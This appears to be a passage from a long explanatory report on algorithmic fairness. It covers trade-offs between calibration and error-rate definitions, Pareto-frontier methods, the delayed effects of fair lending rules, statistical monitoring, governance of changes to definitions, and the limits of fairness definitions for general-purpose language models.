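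Equal accuracy is an easy condition to meet. The earlier lender's model had error rates of 20 percent in both groups, so it was 80 percent accurate in both, but its precision differed by 30 points between them.

Bell and colleagues found no such formula for precision, so they rounded every rate to a whole percentage and had a computer count the combinations that worked. Requiring exact equality left 3,640 combinations, and allowing a ten-point tolerance left 199,314. The totals depend on the rounding, but the increase shows how much a modest tolerance can help. The count was highest when both base rates were near 50 percent.

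### Tests on five datasets

Bell and colleagues then used real records from Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi patients and New York residents in a US census survey. For each combination of outcome and grouping, they checked whether a list could include a given share of the people while keeping the gaps between groups in FPR, FNR and precision small and losing no precision overall. In the main tests, 30 percent of the people on each list were wrong selections. At least one list size met these conditions in 29 of the 32 cases.

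| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Share of people selected for which a fair list existed |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, by sex | 44% and 49% | Any |
| Mathematics exam, urban and rural | 28% and 40% | 5–90% |
| Travel time to work, by race | 49% to 69% | 5–55% |
| Diabetes risk, by sex | 45% and 90% | 5–10% |
| German exam, urban and rural | 9% and 27% | None |
| Ukrainian exam, by sex | 4% and 11% | None |

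They suggest, as a rough guide, that a five-point tolerance can work when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes 20, but they are unsure how well this generalizes. Dividing people into finer groups, for instance by race and sex together, usually makes a solution harder to find because the largest gap in base rates stays the same or grows.

A limited number of places can make a compromise easier to find. If a well-calibrated model selects only the people it rates highest, its precision rises, and higher precision enlarges the fairness region. But small programmes also pass more easily because they reach a small share of each group, which keeps the percentage-point gaps small even when one group fares much worse. Suppose the school district in the earlier example had 20 tutoring places instead of 100, gave 15 to group A and 5 to group B, and filled 80 percent of them in each group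 with pupils who would otherwise fail. It would reach 12 of the 300 such pupils in group A (4 percent) and 4 of the 200 in group B (2 percent). Every gap is under five points, yet a pupil who needs help is twice as likely to get it in group A. This is another reason to use ratios when places are scarce.

The program that chose the lists could also see everyone's actual outcome, which no real model can do. Bell and colleagues reason that if a fair list exists, so does a model that would select it, but such a model might have only memorized the list. They leave open how to find one that works on new people. Their test is therefore most useful when it finds no fair list, because developers can stop looking. When it does find one, a solution is mathematically possible, but developers may not have the data to build a model that achieves it. The lender in the first example may be unable to bring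 group B's false positive rate down to 17 percent without missing more defaulters.

### Keeping calibration and one error rate

If the gaps are too large for any acceptable tolerance, a developer can keep calibration and require only half of separation, either equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates across groups. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show what this requires in *On Fairness and Calibration*. They define the false positive rate for scores as the average score among people without the outcome, and the false negative rate as the average of one minus the score among people with it.

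Suppose the lender with base rates of 50 and 40 percent has a calibrated score that averages 0.8 among defaulters in both groups. The average score among people who repay must then be 0.20 in group A and 0.13 in group B. The lender wants these two averages to match. If it cannot improve its predictions for group A, it can only match them by making its predictions for group B worse.

The method of Pleiss and colleagues does this by chance. It picks some members of group B at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate, 0.4. This preserves calibration, because 40 percent of a random sample of the group will default. The share to replace is the gap divided by the largest increase available:

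(0.200 − 0.133) / (0.400 − 0.133) = 25 percent

People in group B who repay now have an average score of 0.20, the same as in group A. But the average among defaulters in group B has fallen from 0.8 to 0.7, so defaulters' average scores now differ between the groups. If group B's base rate were 20 percent, the lender would have to replace every score in the group and could no longer use the scores to tell its members apart.

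An applicant in group B with a risk of 0.05 may thus get a score of 0.4 and lose the loan. The lender could explain the refusal only by pointing to a random draw, and the applicant would have no mistake in the file to correct. People accept lotteries when claims are equal, as when two pupils equally need the last tutoring place, but here the lender discards evidence that distinguishes the applicants.

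Pleiss and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and add that the method helps nobody in the group with the higher error rate. Another method might spread the errors less arbitrarily, but they prove that no calibrated method that meets the same condition makes fewer of them.

In tests, the method added little error on heart disease data, where the original models already had similar error costs for middle-aged and older patients. On income data, it equalized false negative rates between men and women but widened the gap in false positive rates. It failed on COMPAS data because even giving every white defendant the base rate for white defendants would not have raised their false positive rate to that of Black defendants. Where possible, it is better to collect more informative data about the group that the model predicts badly.

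### Separate conditions for the score and the decision

The two definitions can apply to different outputs. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require the score to be calibrated and the decisions made by applying a single cut-off to that score to have equal error rates.

Their condition is easy to check. A set of decisions can come from a calibrated score with a shared cut-off if, in every group, precision is at least as high as the cut-off and the base rate among unflagged people is below it. The earlier lender with equal error rates and base rates of 50 and 20 percent shows how this works. Its precision was 80 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B. Among unflagged applicants, 20 percent defaulted in group A and 6 percent in group B. The lender can give everyone one of these figures as a score:

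| | Score if flagged | Score if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Group B | 0.50 | 0.06 |

These scores are calibrated by construction. Any cut-off above 0.20 and up to 0.50 flags the same people as before, so the error rates stay equal. The scheme fails at a cut-off of 0.60 because nobody in group B scores that high. The lender would have to look for another pair of equal error rates with higher precision in group B.

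This is consistent with the impossibility results, because the scheme keeps two properties by giving up predictive parity and balanced scores. Precision is still unequal, and defaulters still have a higher average score in group A (0.68) than in group B (0.41).

Using only two scores per group would discard most of the lender's information, so Reich and Vijaykumar first choose the equal error rates that minimize the decision-maker's loss. They then find the calibrated score that produces those rates while staying as close as possible to the best available prediction. On COMPAS data, with a cut-off of 0.54, this method removed the racial gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

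They also used data on whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and bills to simulate a lender that approves anyone with about a 90 percent chance of paying. This time they required only equal approval rates among people who could pay.

| | Approved among people who could pay (more / less educated) | Approved among people who could not | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, no fairness condition | 79.5% / 66.1% | 34.1% / 25.5% | 0.517 |
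| All data, with the condition | 72.7% / 72.7% | 29.9% / 33.9% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive data left out | 60.3% / 51.8% | 20.2% / 23.0% | 0.591 |

The condition cost the lender much less than leaving out sensitive data did, and more people who could repay got loans. But among less educated people who could not repay, the approval rate rose from 25.5 to 33.9 percent. Buijsman would want to know how those loans affected the borrowers.

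The method can also give different scores to two people with the same estimated risk, because it adjusts scores differently in each group and still needs some randomization. A shared cut-off makes the last step look identical for everyone, even though the groups' scores were adjusted differently beforehand. The guarantee also depends on the cut-off, so the error rates may diverge if the lender later changes it. The developer can guard against this by keeping an interval around the cut-off free of scores, but that makes a solution harder to find.

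### Putting weights on the definitions

Developers can also include fairness in what a model learns to optimize. The general formula is:

minimize *L*(θ) + λ × [*w*₁*G*₁(θ) + *w*₂*G*₂(θ) + …]

θ stands for the model's adjustable settings, *L* for its prediction error, and each *G* for the gap on one fairness measure. The weights *w* divide attention among the measures, and λ sets how much fairness counts against accuracy. Suppose one model has a prediction error of 0.30 and gaps of 0.10 and 0.02, and another has an error of 0.31 and gaps of 0.04 and 0.06. With λ = 1 and equal weights, both total 0.36. Any extra weight on the first measure favours the second model. (Amsterdam took a different route and reweighted its training data.)

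*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) presents a version with eight measures. Each is a ratio between two groups, modelled on the four-fifths rule, where 1 means parity. The measures differ in whether they compare groups or matched individuals, whether they accept existing differences in qualifications or correct for them, and whether they cover everyone or only people with the outcome. The formula subtracts the measures because they are ratios, not gaps. As printed, the formula keeps rewarding a ratio after it passes 1, so anyone who adopts it should penalize the distance from 1 instead.

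The experiments used small neural networks trained on four datasets, covering income, reoffending, medical visits and German credit. Raising the fairness weight λ generally made the models fairer and less accurate. On the medical data, however, a small λ slightly improved accuracy, and on the 1,000 German credit records the results were erratic.

Next they held λ constant and moved weight between two measures. The pairs measure compares matched individuals who have the outcome, and the group measure compares average predictions for whole groups.

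| Weight on pairs / groups | Medical visits: pairs, groups | Accuracy | COMPAS data: pairs, groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.87, 0.92 | 84.7% | 0.76, 0.89 | 92.6% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.81, 0.93 | 85.1% | 0.70, 0.92 | 95.7% |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.72, 0.95 | 85.4% | 0.68, 0.94 | 96.3% |

The accuracy figures for the COMPAS data are suspiciously high. COMPAS classified only about 65 percent of defendants correctly in ProPublica's counts, so the model's inputs may have included something that revealed the outcome. The medical results are more trustworthy. In those results, moving weight from pairs to groups worsened one measure by 0.15 and improved the other by 0.03, so most people who care about both would probably choose a weighting near the top row.

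Giving a measure more weight doesn't always improve it. In a few cases, including the COMPAS data, Rahman and colleagues found that both measures got worse as the weight on the group measure approached 1. They don't yet know why. They also assigned the preferences themselves, deciding from published literature that public safety advocates would favour the pairs measure and civil rights organisations the group measure. The experiment therefore shows how weights affect a model, but not whether real opponents would accept the result.

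### Choosing from the Pareto frontier

Trying many weights produces many models, and an organisation can discard any model that is worse than another on one goal and no better on the rest. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier, where improving on one goal means doing worse on another. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) traces a frontier by varying a single fairness weight from 0, where only the decision-maker's losses count, to 1, where only fairness counts.

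A weighted sum can miss part of the frontier. Suppose a lender has three models:

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Fairness gap (points) | Weighted sum, equal weights | Larger weighted term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Z | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Model Y is on the frontier, since X has a larger gap and Z is less accurate. But no choice of weights selects Y, because its weighted sum is always 6 and at least one of X and Z always scores 5 or less. Someone who saw only the models selected this way would think the lender had to choose between the two extremes, X and Z.

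*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method based on Tchebyshev scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall instead of the sum. With equal weights, that rule picks Y. The paper uses the method to balance the decision-maker's goal with two kinds of fairness: whether similar people in different groups get the same decision, and whether they benefit equally from it. A training programme can admit people equally and still fail the second test if some of them lack transport or childcare. In the programme the paper studies, one demographic group was nearly 20 percent less likely than another to secure an internship.

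Randomization is another way to compromise. If the lender assigned each applicant to X or Z by coin toss, it would lose 5 points of accuracy on average and have a gap of at most 5 points, both better than Y. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) shows when randomization improves the frontier like this. Its policies make approval gradually more likely as the score rises, so luck matters most near the cut-off. Such a policy is easier to defend than replacing a quarter of a group's scores, but a rejected applicant could still object that someone with the same file got the loan.

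Gupta and colleagues mainly propose that stakeholders should see the frontier before they commit to a definition. Their example uses German credit data and lets the lender set different rules for different groups. If fairness means making the worst-off group as well off as possible, the lender can keep about 98 percent of its maximum benefit. If fairness means equal benefit for every group, removing the gap entirely leaves the lender with less than 75 percent. The experiments compare policies on five datasets but do not test how people would use a chart of the frontier.

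### What an optimal model can look like

A model on the frontier can still be unfair. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) proves that when a decision-maker trades its own benefit against one fairness measure, every model on the frontier applies a cut-off to each group separately. The cut-offs can differ, and for some measures a group's cut-off selects the people with the lowest probability instead of the highest.

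One of their examples could describe a treatment that helps patients who have a disease and harms those who don't. The fairness measure is the gap in average benefit between two groups. To narrow the gap, the clinic first lowers the cut-off for treatment in one group until it treats everybody there. To narrow it further, the clinic withholds treatment from the members of that group most likely to be ill. The gap closes because that group is worse off. Few clinicians would defend this to a patient, yet no other rule closes the gap with less loss to the clinic.

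US employers can't legally set separate cut-offs on employment tests by race or sex, so part of the frontier may also be unlawful for them. Hiding the characteristic from the model may not help. Wilms and Heitz found that an earlier algorithm, which predicted income without access to sex, had learned to approximate separate cut-offs for men and women. Their proof covers only one fairness measure at a time, so it doesn't describe the frontier for equalized odds, which needs two, or for a compromise between definitions.

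Penalties on gaps between groups can also harm one group without helping another. If a model's error rates for two groups are 10 and 20 percent, raising the first to 20 removes the gap and benefits nobody. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) tests for this by plotting the two groups' prediction errors against each other, and finds that fairness penalties can produce inefficient models. An organisation can run the same check on each candidate model by looking for another with lower error for one group and no higher error for the other.

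### What a weight means

Fairness gaps measured on different scales can have unequal influence on training even when they are given equal weights. Suppose a welfare office wrongly flags 2 percent of honest claimants in one group and 1 percent in another. The gap is 0.01 as a difference but 0.5 as a shortfall from a ratio of 1. If the office gives this shortfall the same weight as some other gap measured as a difference, the ratio will dominate the training, although nobody decided that it should. Dividing each gap by its tolerance puts them on a common scale. With tolerances of 0.05 for differences and 0.2 for ratios, the difference becomes 0.2 and the ratio shortfall becomes 2.5. Values above 1 exceed the tolerance, so the difference is within its limit and the ratio is far outside.

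Even after rescaling, a weight's effect depends on λ, on the data and on how easily the model can improve each measure, so the weight still isn't a moral judgment. In the medical example, a weight of 0.9 on matched pairs still left the group measure at 0.92. Someone who chose 0.5 because both aims seemed equally important would have given up 0.06 on pairs for a gain of 0.01 on groups. Gupta and colleagues similarly warn that the numbers they use for benefits and harms are not moral prescriptions.

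People can judge the consequences of a model more reliably than its weights. An organisation can set tolerances for whatever it considers essential, train models with many different weights, and discard those that break a tolerance or that another model beats. It can then describe a few of the remaining models by their consequences, such as how many more honest claimants in each group would face a check and how much more fraud the office would miss.

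Those numbers should come from people whose records the developers did not use to choose the models. Gupta and colleagues used data from patients with sepsis to measure how much of the range between the worst and best results the frontier covered when every group had the same cut-off. For equal benefit across groups, the frontier covered 97 percent of that range on the training data and 16 percent on new patients, so most of the compromises on the original chart were not available for new patients.

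## Revising the choice after deployment

Tests on past records can't show how a system will affect people once it is in use. New applicants may differ from earlier ones, and the system's own decisions change some people's prospects. A loan can pay for training that leads to a better job, or it can become a debt that ruins the borrower's credit. A system can therefore satisfy a fairness definition perfectly and still harm people, so an organisation needs to check two things after deployment. The fairness output is the figure a definition produces, such as the gap in approval rates. The fairness outcome is how the decisions affect people.

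### How a fair lending rule can harm borrowers

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank that sets a separate credit-score cut-off for each of two groups. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default, so the bank's lending changes each group's average score. The paper compares a bank that only maximizes profit with banks that must also meet either demographic parity or equality of opportunity, which gives people who would repay the same chance of a loan in both groups.

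Suppose that repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 100. A loan then raises a person's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. The bank gains 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it profits on average only if the chance of repayment is above 80 percent. Group B is ten times as large as group A.

| Chance of repaying | Share of group A | Share of group B | Expected change in score from a loan |
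|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 60% | +35 |
| 70% | 20% | 0% | +5 |
| 50% | 0% | 40% | −25 |
| 20% | 60% | 0% | −70 |

The bank lends to about 60 percent of group B under all three policies, because its profit there outweighs anything it loses on the much smaller group A. For group A, the policies have very different results:

| Policy | Share of group A that gets a loan | Average change in score across group A |
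|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 20% | +7 |
| Equality of opportunity | 40% | +8 |
| Demographic parity | 60% | −6 |

An auditor who checked only the approval rates would find no gap under demographic parity, while group A's credit was getting worse.

Liu and colleagues proved that either fairness definition can lower the disadvantaged group's average score, particularly when that group is a small part of the population. The ranking in the example doesn't always hold, since demographic parity can help the group in cases where equality of opportunity harms it. Equality of opportunity can even lead the bank to lend less to the group than it would if it only maximized profit. In the paper's model, a bank that only maximizes profit never lowers a group's average score, but this assumes, as in the example, that a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be profitable than to raise the borrower's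 expected score.

Errors in the data can change whether a fairness constraint helps a group. If a bank underestimates how many people in the group would repay, it lends them too little without a constraint, so adding one is more likely to help them.

The model covers one round of lending and assumes that a rejected applicant's score stays the same, which leaves out, for example, someone who loses a job because they couldn't borrow money for a car. As an alternative to both definitions, Liu and colleagues suggest raising the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would lend to 40 percent of group A and give up all its profit on that group. But the bank could find that percentage only if it could predict how loans change people's scores.

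### What later work found

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a training method that accounts for delayed effects. The method uses a measure of how a deployed model affected each person and requires a new model to meet fairness conditions on that measure. Developers can also add ordinary fairness definitions, though the paper leaves testing the combination to future work.

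Short-term and long-term fairness don't always conflict. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) finds that one short-term requirement, called benefit fairness, can be compatible with long-term fairness. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) studied a decision-maker who selects people repeatedly, and calculated how much utility the decision-maker loses by being fair. In the short term, the loss can be large even when the groups are nearly identical. Over the long term, simple policies of investing in people can remove the disparities with little loss of utility.

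*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* shows that a fairer policy can eventually be better for the lender too. It evaluates policies from the Pareto frontier, each on the population that the policy creates. If fairness means doing as well as possible by the worst-off group, the result depends on disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point, where a loan is just worth making. Suppose a loan would leave these applicants less costly to the lender next time than a rejection would. Then for every policy that puts too little weight on fairness, some fairer policy is better for the lender, the applicants or both, and worse for neither. If fairness instead means equal burdens across groups, the policy may reject more people in the advantaged group, so the same result also requires the lender's gains on the disadvantaged group to exceed its losses on the advantaged group.

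A lender's predictions can become more accurate because borrowers are worse off. Suppose a borrower has a 50 percent chance of repaying a loan but defaults, and their chance of repaying the next one falls to 20 percent. If the lender predicts default on that loan, it will be wrong 20 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent before. An organisation that monitors only accuracy could mistake this for success.

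### Chowdhury and Klautzer's five stages

*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes fairness as needing continuous maintenance because data keep changing. Chowdhury and Klautzer (2025) propose a procedure for this in *Shaping an adaptive approach to address the ambiguity of fairness in AI*. They appeal to the American pragmatists Charles Peirce, William James and John Dewey, whom they describe as seeking practical solutions that suit a context and change with new information, rather than absolute truths. On this view, several definitions of fairness can be "true" or "good", depending on the social context and their results.

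The procedure has five stages, illustrated here with a welfare office that uses a model to choose claims for fraud checks:

1. Conceptualization. The organisation and the people affected negotiate what fairness means for this use. Claimants might say that honest people shouldn't lose income because of a check.
2. Formalization. Analysts express that idea as one or more mathematical definitions, and the participants set success criteria, which state how far results may depart from the ideal. They might allow a gap of 5 percentage points in false positive rates.
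3. Coding. Developers apply the definitions to the office's data.
4. Output. The office uses the resulting figures to compare its options, for example to choose between two models.
5. Outcome. Once the decisions have had an effect, the participants judge whether it matches the idea they started with. If honest claimants are still missing rent payments, the participants go back to the first or second stage.

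The higher the stakes, the more say people get in the first stage. For film recommendations, Chowdhury and Klautzer think outreach may be enough, which means the company tells users how its algorithm works. For a system like COMPAS, which can affect someone's freedom, they recommend a "collaborative" relationship or "shared leadership". They don't specify who judges the stakes, so a welfare office that considers its checks a minor inconvenience could decide that outreach is enough.

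The fifth stage is the most useful addition to the selection guides, which mostly end once someone has chosen a definition. Chowdhury and Klautzer expect the success criteria to account for delayed harms, but the criteria can do this only if one of them measures the outcome. In the lending example, participants who only limited the gap in approval rates would have missed the fall in group A's credit scores. They would also have needed a criterion such as "group A's average score must not fall within two years" and someone to collect the scores.

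Chowdhury and Klautzer acknowledge that consensus may be hard to reach when interests conflict deeply, and that dominant participants may skew the result. They see the slower process as a benefit in critical uses. They also propose a shared library of past cases, so that later groups can see which trade-offs earlier groups made and how those worked out.

### Whether two known cases can validate the procedure

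Chowdhury and Klautzer apply their procedure to COMPAS and to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's since-revoked order on AI. They find three faults with COMPAS:

- Its error rates differed by race.
- Its 137 inputs predicted no better than a simple model that used only age and the number of previous convictions.
- Its secrecy made it hard for defendants to challenge their scores.

They argue that early discussions with stakeholders could have alerted the developers to inputs that stand in for race, and that poor results against the success criteria would have prompted a revision.

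Critics say the executive order gave little attention to the people in the US whom AI affects most and did not specify how fairness might differ between, for instance, health care and criminal justice. It also had no benchmarks for fairness measures and no process for revising them.

Chowdhury and Klautzer chose these cases because other researchers had already studied them extensively, and they argue that finding the same faults validates the procedure. This is weak evidence because they knew the faults in advance. For the executive order, they cite the critics whose conclusions they call "easily predicted". The procedure also requires stakeholder engagement, success criteria and regular revision, so any policy without these will fail it. They didn't try it on a system that was working well, so nobody knows how often it would find fault without good reason.

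The COMPAS case also depends on an assumption about what stakeholders would have chosen. Judges, defendants and victims might have settled on predictive parity, which COMPAS roughly met by race. COMPAS would then have satisfied their criteria, and its unequal error rates would not have prompted a revision until someone objected to the outcome. The five stages also don't require a comparison with a simpler model.

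Chowdhury and Klautzer describe the two illustrations as an initial analysis. In a stronger test, some teams would use the procedure on new systems before launch, while others would use an ordinary selection guide. Researchers could then compare the problems each team predicted with the ones that later occurred.

### FAIR and monitoring by AI agents

Repeating these stages for every system would take a lot of staff time. FAIR ("fairness adaptation through AI-augmented responsiveness") would give much of the routine work to AI agents. Arun Rai, Jing Tian and Ling Xue present it in *FAIR: A Design Theory for Artificial Intelligence Fairness* (MIS Quarterly, September 2026).

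In an interview with Livingston (2026) in *Q&A*, Tian compares fairness to cybersecurity, which an organisation can't deal with in a single inspection. She gives the example of an AI system that prioritises patients in an emergency department. A doctor might want the same criteria for everyone, a patient advocate might want priority for underserved communities, and an administrator might want to treat as many people as possible. All three goals are legitimate, so the conflict will return whenever regulations, priorities or expectations change.

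FAIR divides a decision-making system into three layers: the data, the model, and the rules that turn predictions into decisions. This helps an organisation find the source of a problem. Suppose a welfare model flags honest claimants in one group more often than in others. The fault may be in the data if caseworkers used to check that group more, or in the model if it makes poor predictions for that group. It may be in the decision rule if many people in that group score just above the cut-off.

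At each layer, people and AI agents repeat a cycle of "surfacing" and "resolving" problems. Agents monitor the system and report new disparities, and people decide which ones need attention. Agents then propose and test changes, and people weigh the trade-offs and decide which to approve.

A central team sets minimum requirements for monitoring, documentation, accountability and human approval across the organisation. The teams that run each system adapt the process to their own decisions. Oversight increases with the stakes, so a tool that recommends products might make routine adjustments with little human review, while one that affects medical treatment would need much more.

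FAIR is a design theory, a reasoned set of principles for building something. It is derived from earlier research on fairness, paradoxes and working with AI, and the paper's published summary reports no trial in an organisation, so it is unclear whether agents would find more problems than ordinary monitoring does, or how carefully people would examine the agents' proposals. An agent can also test hundreds of changes and recommend one that passed by luck. The person approving the change should know how many the agent tried and see the results of testing the chosen one on new data.

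### Software that changes its own rules

Farahani, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) had earlier proposed relying less on human approval. In *On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems*, they argue that involving people every time a fairness requirement changes is neither practical nor cost-effective, and that software should handle some changes automatically.

One example is a supermarket's online shop during a pandemic. At first, every shopper has equal access to every item. When long queues form, the supermarket gives shoppers aged 65 or over priority from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. When stock runs low, it limits everyone to 20 items per trip. The government then requires the shop to sell health-related items without restriction, which conflicts with both new rules.

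The software records who set each rule, whom it affects and which data it uses. It then repeatedly monitors the shop, analyses which rules are failing, plans a response and executes it. For example, it can enforce the priority period either by removing items from younger shoppers' baskets or by sending those shoppers away from the site. It chooses the second option as safer because that affects only the shoppers' access, while the first alters orders, which the rule on health items also uses.

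But a 40-year-old who needs medicine at 11 a.m. can't buy it if the shop has sent them away, so the second option violates the government's rule too. The software missed this conflict because it checks for rules that use the same data, not for rules that affect the same purchase. Finding conflicts gets harder as rules accumulate, since 4 rules form 6 pairs and 20 rules form 190. Farahani and colleagues warn that their approach may not scale, and they leave the techniques for carrying out the changes to future work.

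Automatic changes are reasonable when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, as with extending a priority period by half an hour. The definition used for fraud checks affects who loses income, so a person should approve any change to it.

### Distinguishing a real gap from chance

Before people or agents respond to a disparity, they need to know whether it could be due to chance. Suppose a welfare office checks a random sample of claims each month, whether or not its model flagged them. One month, the sample includes 200 honest claimants from each of two groups. The model had flagged 34 claimants in group A (17 percent) and 46 in group B (23 percent), a gap of 6 percentage points.

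With 200 people in each group and a false positive rate near 20 percent, the 95 percent margin of error on the gap is:

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.078

The office therefore can't tell a gap below about 8 points from chance. The true gap could be anything from 14 points against group B to 2 points against group A.

This doesn't show that the model is fair. If the tolerance is 5 points, the result is consistent with both a pass and a serious failure, so the office should record it as undecided. Even identical rates in the two samples would not establish that the true gap is within 5 points. For that, the office needs more people:

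| Honest claimants sampled in each group | Margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|
| 200 | 7.8 points |
| 500 | 5.0 points |
| 800 | 3.9 points |
| 3,000 | 2.0 points |

Small samples also miss real problems. If the true gap is 8 points, a monthly check of 200 people per group will fail to distinguish it from chance about half the time.

Frequent checks, however, can raise false alarms. Even with no real gap, each check has a 5 percent chance of raising one, and 12 independent monthly checks have a 46 percent chance of raising at least one. Combining four months of samples reduces the margin of error to about 4 points, but it can hide a change. A gap of 10 points against group A for two months, followed by 10 points against group B for two months, averages to zero. The office should look at both the monthly and the combined figures and watch for gaps in either direction. A model's bias can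 reverse in use, as it did in Amsterdam's welfare pilot.

Publishing the margin of error with each result shows these limits. *A Fairness-Aware and Bias-Resilient XAI Framework for Equitable Financial Decision-Making* (2025) reports these margins for a lending system tested on US mortgage data. The system's demographic parity score, where higher is fairer, rose from 0.74 (range 0.72 to 0.76) to 0.92 (0.90 to 0.94), so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The system also has a drift trigger, an alarm for changes over time.

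Monitoring also burdens honest claimants, because finding 200 of them in each group requires the office to check at least 400 a month, many of whom the model would not have flagged. The office should keep paying them during the check.

### Deciding when the definition can change

When a system fails its fairness test, the organisation can pass by repairing the system or changing the test. It can be hard to tell a good reason for changing the test from an excuse. The model in the earlier fraud-check example had equal false positive rates but false discovery rates of 71 and 83 percent. Suppose the office had originally required false discovery rates within 5 percentage points of each other. The model fails, and a manager proposes requiring equal false positive rates instead. That definition is better for protecting honest claimants, but it is also more convenient for the manager because the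 model already meets it.

The office could also keep trying definitions until its model passes one. If the model had a 30 percent chance of passing each of ten definitions, and the results were independent, it would have a 97 percent chance of passing at least one.

A failed test should therefore lead first to a repair of the data, the model or the cut-off. To change the definition, the organisation should need a reason that would have been just as good if the system had passed. These rules would keep the two kinds of change apart:

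| What triggers the review | What can change | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| A gap exceeds the tolerance by more than the margin of error | The data, model or cut-off, but not the definition | The system's manager, after a check by someone outside the team |
| A result stays undecided for several months | The size of the sample, but not the tolerance | The system's manager |
| People are worse off although the system meets its definition | The definition | A panel that includes people affected by the system |
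| New evidence shows that the target is distorted | The target, and the definition if it depends on the target | The same panel |
| A flag has new consequences, such as stopping payments | The definition, after a fresh assessment of the harms | The same panel |
| The law changes | Whatever the law requires | The organisation's lawyers and the panel |

Complaints and appeals can provide the evidence for any of these reviews. The organisation should also schedule a review at least once a year, because a system that nobody complains about may still be causing harm.

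Neither the team that runs the system nor the company that sold it should approve changes to the system's fairness test. The panel that approves them should include some of the people who helped choose the original definition, since they know what it was meant to protect. *Moving Beyond Principles* (Burtscher and Dolata, 2026) offers a matrix that is a starting point for assigning the other duties. It sorts fairness practices by organisational role and degree of obligation across the whole life of a system.

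For each proposed change to a definition, the organisation should record and publish:

- the current definition and tolerance, and the system's results under them;
- the reason for the change, and whether anyone raised it before the results came in;
- every other definition that staff tested, with the results;
- how many people in each group would gain or lose;
- who approved the change and who objected;
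- the date on which the new definition takes effect, and the date of the next review.

In the fraud-check example, the second item would probably be the most revealing. If the office knew from the start that checks stop people's payments, it should explain why it didn't choose equal false positive rates then. If it began stopping payments only last month, the change is easier to defend.

The organisation should keep the earlier failure on the record after the change. It should test the system against the new definition using data collected after the panel's decision, and keep publishing the old measure alongside the new one for at least a year. Anyone can then see if the false discovery rates, which the office no longer controls, rise to 71 and 90 percent.

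These rules make revision slow, which is a problem if the current definition is harming people. The bank in the lending example would keep lowering group A's credit scores while its panel deliberated. So pausing a system should be much easier than changing its fairness definition. A duty manager could suspend the model the same day and return to the previous procedure, provided that procedure isn't worse, while the panel reviews the definition.

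## Applying fairness definitions to general-purpose language models

Fairness definitions were written for systems that make one kind of decision about a known population. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers almost any request from anyone. One person may use it to edit an email while an employer uses the same model to rank job applicants. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that no such model can be fair in general under any of the standard definitions.

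### Why the definitions don't transfer

Demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all compare rates between groups, so someone has to decide which people to count. A court can count its own defendants, but a chatbot has no fixed population. The same model can also be fair in one population and unfair in another. Suppose a model recommends every applicant who has a degree. In one city, half of each group has a degree, so it recommends both groups at the same rate. In another, 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other have degrees, so it recommends the second group half as often. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that no nontrivial model can be fair across every population it might serve.

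Equalized odds and predictive parity also need an outcome to compare predictions against. A request for help with an email has no such outcome, so false positives and base rates are undefined.

A simpler definition, fairness through unawareness, requires keeping sensitive characteristics out of the data. A lender can delete the gender column from a table, but ordinary text isn't organized into columns, and deleting details from it can remove information the reader needs. Anthis and colleagues give the example of Alice, who had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Without "Portugal", the reader can't infer that she probably went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Deleting explicit mentions also wouldn't be enough, since language models can guess people's age, location and gender from what they write.

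Individual fairness needs a measure of how similar two people are, and counterfactual fairness needs a causal model. Both are hard to specify even for a single loan decision. A general-purpose model would need different ones for different uses, because two people who are alike as borrowers may be very different as patients.

Another approach, called fair representations, converts people's data into a form that no longer reveals the sensitive characteristic. But a lender may want a language model to ignore gender, while a doctor needs the same model to consider whether a patient is pregnant. Removing every characteristic that is sensitive in some use would leave the model too little information for most tasks.

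Combining models that are each fair can also produce an unfair system. Suppose two screening models each pass half of group A and half of group B. They pass the same people in group A but different people in group B, with no overlap. An employer that interviews only applicants who pass both will interview half of group A and nobody from group B.

"Impossibility" is too strong a word for most of what Anthis and colleagues show. Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. proved that certain fairness definitions contradict each other, whereas Anthis and colleagues mainly show that nobody can specify and check a definition for every use of a language model at once. They acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that new frameworks might avoid the problems. Their argument also leaves open whether a model can be fair in each use that someone tests.

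### What changes with one fixed task

Most of these difficulties shrink if an employer uses the model only to rank applicants for one job.

| What a definition needs | Chatbot open to everyone | Model that ranks applicants for one job |
|---|---|---|
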